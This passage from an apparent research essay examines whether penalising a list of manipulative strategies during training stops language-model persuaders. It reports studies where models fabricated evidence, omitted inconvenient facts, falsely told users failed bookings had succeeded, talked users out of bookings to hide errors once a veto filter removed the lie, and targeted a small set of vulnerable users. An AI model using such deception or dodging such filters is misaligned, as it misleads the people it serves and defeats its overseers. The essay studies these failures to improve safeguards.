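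The penalty depends only on whether a strategy appears, not on how often, so a sender that uses one invented fact can add five more without increasing the penalty. This may be one reason the penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones.

The table shows how training changed the senders. The belief-shift percentages in the first row follow from the figures above.

| Training | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B |
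|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 100 steps | +76% | +132% | more than +25% | more than +25% |
| Penalty, 200 steps | +27% | +26% | −57% | −55% |
| Clean examples first, then penalty, 200 steps | +31% | +49% | −72% | −61% |

("Clean examples" are arguments by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, in which the auditing software had found no misaligned strategy.)

Wei and colleagues don't state the baseline for the percentages in the lower two rows, but they presumably compare each sender with itself just before the penalised training began. If so, the penalised senders became somewhat more persuasive while using fewer than half as many misaligned strategies, but they gained much less than the senders trained without a penalty.

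The choice of baseline also affects how large the reductions look. If training without a penalty raises the number of misaligned strategies by 25%, a 57% fall from the starting level is a fall of about 65% from the level the sender would have reached without the penalty. The 72% reduction is for a sender that had already learned from clean examples, and so started with fewer misaligned strategies.

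### Did the prosecutors find a substitute?

These results are somewhat encouraging for defenders of the finite-mechanisms reply, because the penalised senders could not easily replace whatever the penalty removed. They had the same incentive to persuade as the other senders and twice as many training steps, yet they didn't come close to the 0.86 that the others reached. If they began at the same belief shifts as the unguided senders, they ended at about 0.62 and 0.47, which is just over 70% and just over half of 0.86.

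Those fractions aren't estimates of R, which counts only manipulative influence outside the list. They also include honest argument, which a prosecutor with good evidence should be able to use, and listed strategies that the penalty failed to remove. Unlisted manipulation could be close to zero or most of what was left.

The game also made it unusually hard to replace fabricated evidence with another method of persuasion. The receiver was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true", so an invented confession counted as a real one. Few other methods could be as powerful, and a sender with three turns and a fixed set of evidence had little room to look for them, less than a seller has in a sales conversation.

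The senders may also have found substitutes that nobody looked for. The same model was the receiver, the judge that imposed the penalties and the auditor that later counted misaligned strategies. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, which is good evidence that it recognises the 11 misaligned strategies. But the students only checked verdicts on those 11 and did not search for others.

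Some likely substitutes are on the list as permitted strategies. The 31 "aligned" strategies include time pressure, scarcity, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which is often unconscious according to the list. A sender that moved from threats to time pressure would have improved its alignment score. The results for penalised senders count only misaligned strategies, so they can't show whether this happened. Running the auditor's other 31 questions on the same games would be an easy way to find out.

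The penalty also missed the omission of inconvenient evidence, which is not among the 11 misaligned strategies. In the case of the sailor's bag, the prosecutor no longer invented a confession after penalised training, but the judge's estimated probability of guilt still rose from 10% to 35% and then 82% in two turns. In those turns, the prosecutor never mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself. This omission did not replace a penalised strategy, because the unpenalised prosecutor had left out the same testimony. Judges also expect prosecutors to argue one side, and this judge had been warned about it, but a customer who asks a chatbot for neutral advice has had no such warning.

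Wei and colleagues may have ended training too soon for substitution to appear. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, using a language model to judge the answers against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different developer graded the model's answers to new questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. After that, the stronger judge's score fell from its peak of 31%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Wei and colleagues stopped at 200 steps and relied on their training judge to measure misaligned strategies, so they would probably have missed a similar decline, although the tasks are too different to compare step counts directly.

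The last difficulty is that the judge was a language model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgements of persuasive arguments with what had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A sender trained on such a receiver gets little reward for discovering a new way to work on people's emotions. Wei and colleagues repeated their tests with a second receiver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found similar trends, but that receiver was also a language model.

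### When a filter removed the lies

An older experiment did find a substitute. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking system returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to give poor ratings when the chatbot admits the failure. Over training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

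The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and "veto" harmful ones, which removed them from the training data. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a set of written principles
- a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations used as examples of what to avoid

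No version was clearly the best. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour and could stop the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. But it then learned to talk users out of booking, which kept those who changed their minds from finding out about the error. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

The substitution argument predicts this result, at least for tactics. The chatbot had already used the new tactic in training without a veto, as one of several ways it avoided admitting the error. When the filter removed the outright lie, the new tactic became more useful.

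It is a less clear success for the argument at the level of mechanisms. Both tactics hide the failed booking from the user, so a list with an entry for concealment already covers them. In fact, the vetoing model could see the error, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It still let many of these conversations through. The list had no gap here, but the model that applied it didn't recognise the new tactic as a case of something on the list. This was the sixth premise of the finite-mechanisms reply, and it failed although the others may well have held. (GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, so a current one would probably catch more.)

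The vetoes failed differently when users asked for support with problems such as gambling or drug use. The vetoing model removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining ones, which looked much milder. A filter can therefore remove the worst examples of a method and still leave enough borderline ones for the persuader to learn it.

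An audit of average behaviour could easily miss this result. In another version of the support setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would see two of these users on average, and would see none about one time in eight.

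Companies use real customers' reactions in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that learns partly from how often people respond to a message with "Love". The researchers warn that this signal would over-weight positive tone on its own, so they combine it with checks on factuality and other qualities. An auditor would find it harder to object to a gradual drift towards warmth than to a false booking, because each message could be appropriate when read alone.

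### Penalising false beliefs

One way to avoid gaps in a list of techniques is to penalise the system for the listener's false beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this in several kinds of conversation, including one between a house seller and a potential buyer. The house has five features, such as a garage or a quiet location. After each message, a language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature, and the paper measures deception by how far those beliefs are from the truth.

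If a seller says that a house with only a driveway has "plenty of room for your car", and the buyer concludes that it has a garage, this measure counts the mistake without anyone having to classify the seller's sentence. It would also catch misleading omissions if they leave the buyer with a false belief about one of the five features. Abdulhai and colleagues found that it matched people's judgements of deception better than measures that examine statements one at a time. A model trained against deception deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models, but this figure does not compare the model with itself before training.

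A complete list of tactics matters much less for this kind of deception. But the method needs a list of facts, and someone has to know the truth about each one. That may not be possible in a murder trial, where the most important fact is the one in dispute. The measure also misses manipulation that leaves beliefs accurate, such as wearing down a tired buyer who already knows that the house has no garage.

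### A more decisive experiment

None of these experiments measures how much manipulative influence over people remains when someone enforces a good list. Costello and colleagues tested human participants and told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, but they didn't train the model to work around that rule. A better experiment would combine training, human listeners and a search for unlisted methods.

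The first problem is that R should exclude honest persuasion. Suppose the laptop retailer offers two models of similar price and quality, and a chatbot introduces itself as a neutral adviser. For each customer, a computer secretly picks one laptop at random as the target and rewards the chatbot for moving the customer towards it. Customers rate their confidence that each laptop is the better buy before and after the conversation. A fair adviser would give the same information whichever laptop was the target, so the average movement towards the target would be zero. Any consistent movement towards it is steering, even if every statement is true.

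The researchers would train several chatbots from the same starting model. One would have no list to obey. A second would pay a penalty for specific tactics, such as false stock counters, and a third for every entry on a mechanism-level list. A fourth would have the same mechanism-level list with one entry secretly withheld, preferably a mechanism on which the first chatbot relied heavily. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

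| List enforced in training | Movement towards the target (points out of 100) | Share of effect that survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 100% |
| Tactics | 10 | 83% |
| Mechanisms, one withheld | 8 | 67% |
| Mechanisms, complete list | 3 | 25% |

The last column divides each effect by the 12 points that the unrestricted chatbot achieved. Here, enforcing the tactic-level list removes little of the effect, while enforcing the mechanism-level list removes three quarters of it. That result would support the reply.

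Withholding an entry tests whether training can find a gap in the list. If the fourth chatbot also reached only 3 points, it failed to find a strong method that was available and unpenalised. Weak training would then explain the low figure for the complete list better than good coverage would. If the fourth chatbot reached 8 points by using the withheld mechanism, its training could evidently find a gap of that size. Even then, a model that has read thousands of pages about scarcity or social proof will find those mechanisms more easily than a mechanism nobody has described.

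The researchers would need to withhold overlapping entries together. In the laptop experiment, a penalty for time pressure would probably catch many uses of scarcity, so withholding scarcity alone would not leave much of a gap in the list. Yang and colleagues met the same problem when they randomly dropped criteria from their lists during training, which made the lists harder to exploit. If three criteria express nearly the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time.

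People who haven't seen the list and don't know which chatbot wrote which conversation should then label the persuasion methods they find in the transcripts, without preset categories. A different group, who don't know how well each method worked, should decide whether it falls under a listed mechanism, using definitions written before training began.

The 3-point effect that remains when the complete list is enforced could have two explanations. The software that imposed the penalties may have missed new tactics that use listed mechanisms, as in the booking experiment, or the list may lack a mechanism. To find out which, the researchers could give the software the coders' corrections and train the chatbot again. If the effect disappeared, the software had been missing tactics that the list already covered. If it persisted and the coders kept finding a method that fitted no entry, the list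 would need a new entry.

The experiment would need a manageable number of participants. Costello and colleagues had about 400 people in each condition and estimated the change in belief to within about 2 points. Four times as many people per condition would halve that margin, so testing four chatbots would take about 6,400 people, fewer than Akbulut and colleagues recruited. Training needs far more conversations than that, so the researchers would have to start with simulated customers and then retrain on rounds of conversations with real ones. They should also train each chatbot several times, because different runs may find different methods and R depends on the strongest method. The best run's result will be partly due to luck, so they would have to test that chatbot again on new people.

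An experiment that trains chatbots to manipulate people needs strict limits, such as fictitious purchases and a full explanation afterwards. Some evidence suggests that such explanations work. After Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims that a standard GPT-4o had made in support of a conspiracy theory, people believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

A single conversation about laptops would still not test the slow methods for which the professional record is weakest. Testing those would require the same customers to return over several months to a chatbot that remembered them, with the reward depending on what they believed at the end. This would be slower, more expensive and harder to justify ethically, but it would allow time for a question about a customer's daughter to have an effect.
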